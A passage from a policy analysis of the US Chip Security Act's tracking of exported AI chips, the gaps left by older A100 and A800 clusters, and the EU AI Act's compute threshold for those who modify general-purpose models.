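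The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could track the chips. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

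### Chips that are already installed

The Chip Security Act defines the chips it covers by their export-control class. A100s and A800s should qualify, since the export controls already apply to both. But the main duty applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad:

- A company in Malaysia that keeps using its own A100s has no new duty. If it sells them to another company there, the sale counts as a transfer.
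- Chips inside the United States are exempt, whatever their age. This covers Perlmutter in California as well as any new cluster.
- NVIDIA sold A800s to China legally until October 2023, so most of those now in Chinese data centres are not diverted chips, and US officials could hardly audit them without China's cooperation.

Commerce would also be able to verify the owner and location of chips already "exported" and keep a record of them, which could extend tracking to older clusters outside the United States. But the record is optional, and the power to demand information for it applies to people handling chips now "being exported". Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it would help verify a future treaty. This is reasonable, especially since a treaty on AI training would also have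 to account for older clusters.

Commerce may not have the staff for such a record. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not include a programme to find and inspect A100s that left the United States years ago.

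NVIDIA's own tracking software also supports only newer chips. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company said on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say whether customers must enrol older equipment. Customers cannot currently enrol A100s, because NVIDIA lists support only for Hopper and two later generations. Of these, only the two later generations can prove their identity cryptographically.

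Rules on remote access could reach further, because they can apply each time someone rents a chip. In November 2026 Commerce issued rules meant to stop restricted companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export controls. They also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin reports. If the limits on remote use cover A100s, they could make it harder for a restricted company to rent a few dozen nodes abroad, but they would not affect a cluster the company already owns.

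### Whether older clusters defeat the purpose

If every AI chip exported from 2028 onward reported its location, someone with 16 suitable A100 nodes could still download R1 and fine-tune all of its parameters without using a tracked chip. The roughly 100,000 A800s that Chinese companies ordered in 2023 would fill about 390 clusters of 32 nodes (author's calculation), although many are probably in much larger clusters and some may be plug-in cards. By this argument, tracking new chips would not affect the post-training of open models. The argument and the replies below are the author's own reasoning.

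The problem also affects newer chips. A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, so it wouldn't detect a company retraining an open model on licensed H100s. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is doing. Huizenga's version no longer mentions them, and it states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch.

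The bill's sponsors have a different aim, described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* as stopping smuggling and denying adversaries computing power. The committee approved the bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The older chips matter less for that aim. In BF16 arithmetic, 100,000 A800s are equal to about 32,000 H100s, and the 128 A100s in 16 nodes are equal to about 40 (author's calculation). It would be unfair to call the bill a failure for not controlling fine-tuning, which it can't be counted on to do.

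Clusters suitable for full-parameter training are much easier to find than single servers, which would help anyone who wanted to control such training. They need fast links and many GPUs in one place, and the largest are well known. Operators of public supercomputers decide who may use them and keep records of every job, so a register of these sites would be feasible. Private clusters are harder to find because companies publish little about them and they don't use enough power to stand out. Based on An and colleagues' measurement, 16 to 32 DGX servers use only 67 to 134 kilowatts before cooling (author's calculation), a tiny load for a modern data centre. An owner could also assemble a cluster from used servers, so a register would have to cover smaller sites or second-hand sales as well.

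Newer models may outgrow these clusters. Kimi K3 would need 67 nodes with offloading and 134 without, scaling up from R1's requirement (author's calculation), though better software could lower both numbers. Missing kernels are another obstacle for now. But some new models are smaller. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, would need only 18 to 36 nodes by the same scaling, and R1 remains available to anyone who has downloaded it.

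The stock of untracked chips will also get newer. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act gives Commerce until about December 2027 to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the original bill, and that improved mechanisms might take about four years. The Act won't require tracking for chips exported before the first requirements take effect unless they change hands. An owner who can't retrain K3 on A100s may therefore be able to use untracked H100s or B200s.

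Pre-training is a better target for chip controls than post-training, because a few dozen older nodes can adapt a frontier model but would need years to create one. However, Meta's RSC-1, one of the largest A100 clusters, has 16,000 GPUs and could process V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in 27 to 47 days at the speeds assumed earlier, if it ran as efficiently as a small cluster (author's calculation). Controls on new chips can still slow the development of larger models. They could also limit post-training indirectly, if the companies that release open models could no longer get enough chips to train them.

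Adapters weaken the case for any rule built around full-parameter training, because they often do the same job on three to six nodes. A register that started at 16 nodes would miss all these runs. Lowering the threshold to three would cover them, but it would also include many ordinary companies and university departments.

### Rules based on compute

The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects few current modifications to reach that level, according to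 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The guidelines provide for a review, so the Commission can revise the one-third threshold.

For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold is easy to estimate:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens / 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

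That is equivalent to further training on 4.9 trillion tokens. The table compares it with the runs estimated earlier.

| Modification of V3 or R1 | Share of the threshold | Time on 256 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 40,000 examples | 0.002% | 13–23 minutes |
| SFT, 460,000 examples | 0.02% | 2.6–4.3 hours |
| Continued pre-training, 10 billion tokens | 0.2% | 28–47 hours |
| RL like R1's | about 17% | 2–3 months |
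| Continued pre-training, 1 trillion tokens | 20% | 4–6.5 months |
| One-third of V3's pre-training | 100% | 19–32 months |

These are the author's calculations. The RL row compares GPU-hours, which probably overstates RL's share because generating answers takes less arithmetic per hour than training. Even by this measure, R1's complete RL, which turned a general model into a leading reasoning model, falls far below the threshold. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much post-training changes a model.

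The law firm CMS calls the compute figure an indicative rule of thumb in *General-purpose AI models*, and the Commission judges significant changes case by case. A much smaller run could in principle count as significant if it gave a model dangerous new abilities. The modifier's duties would then cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold applies only to outsiders. When the original developer trains its model further, the result legally remains the same model.

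Unlike the US tracking proposals, the EU rule doesn't depend on where the chips are or when someone bought them, so a run on A100s counts the same as one on B300s. But it relies on developers to report their own compute, and it applies to models they place on the EU market. A group that secretly retrains R1 for its own use would probably escape both systems.

The threshold can be much lower when the original developer doesn't disclose enough to estimate the model's training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modifier then uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. For a model with R1's active parameters, the lower figure corresponds to about 150 billion tokens, which 256 A100s could process in 17 to 30 days (author's calculation). Continued pre-training of such a model on an older cluster could therefore make the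 cluster's owner a provider, while the same run on V3 would fall far below the threshold.
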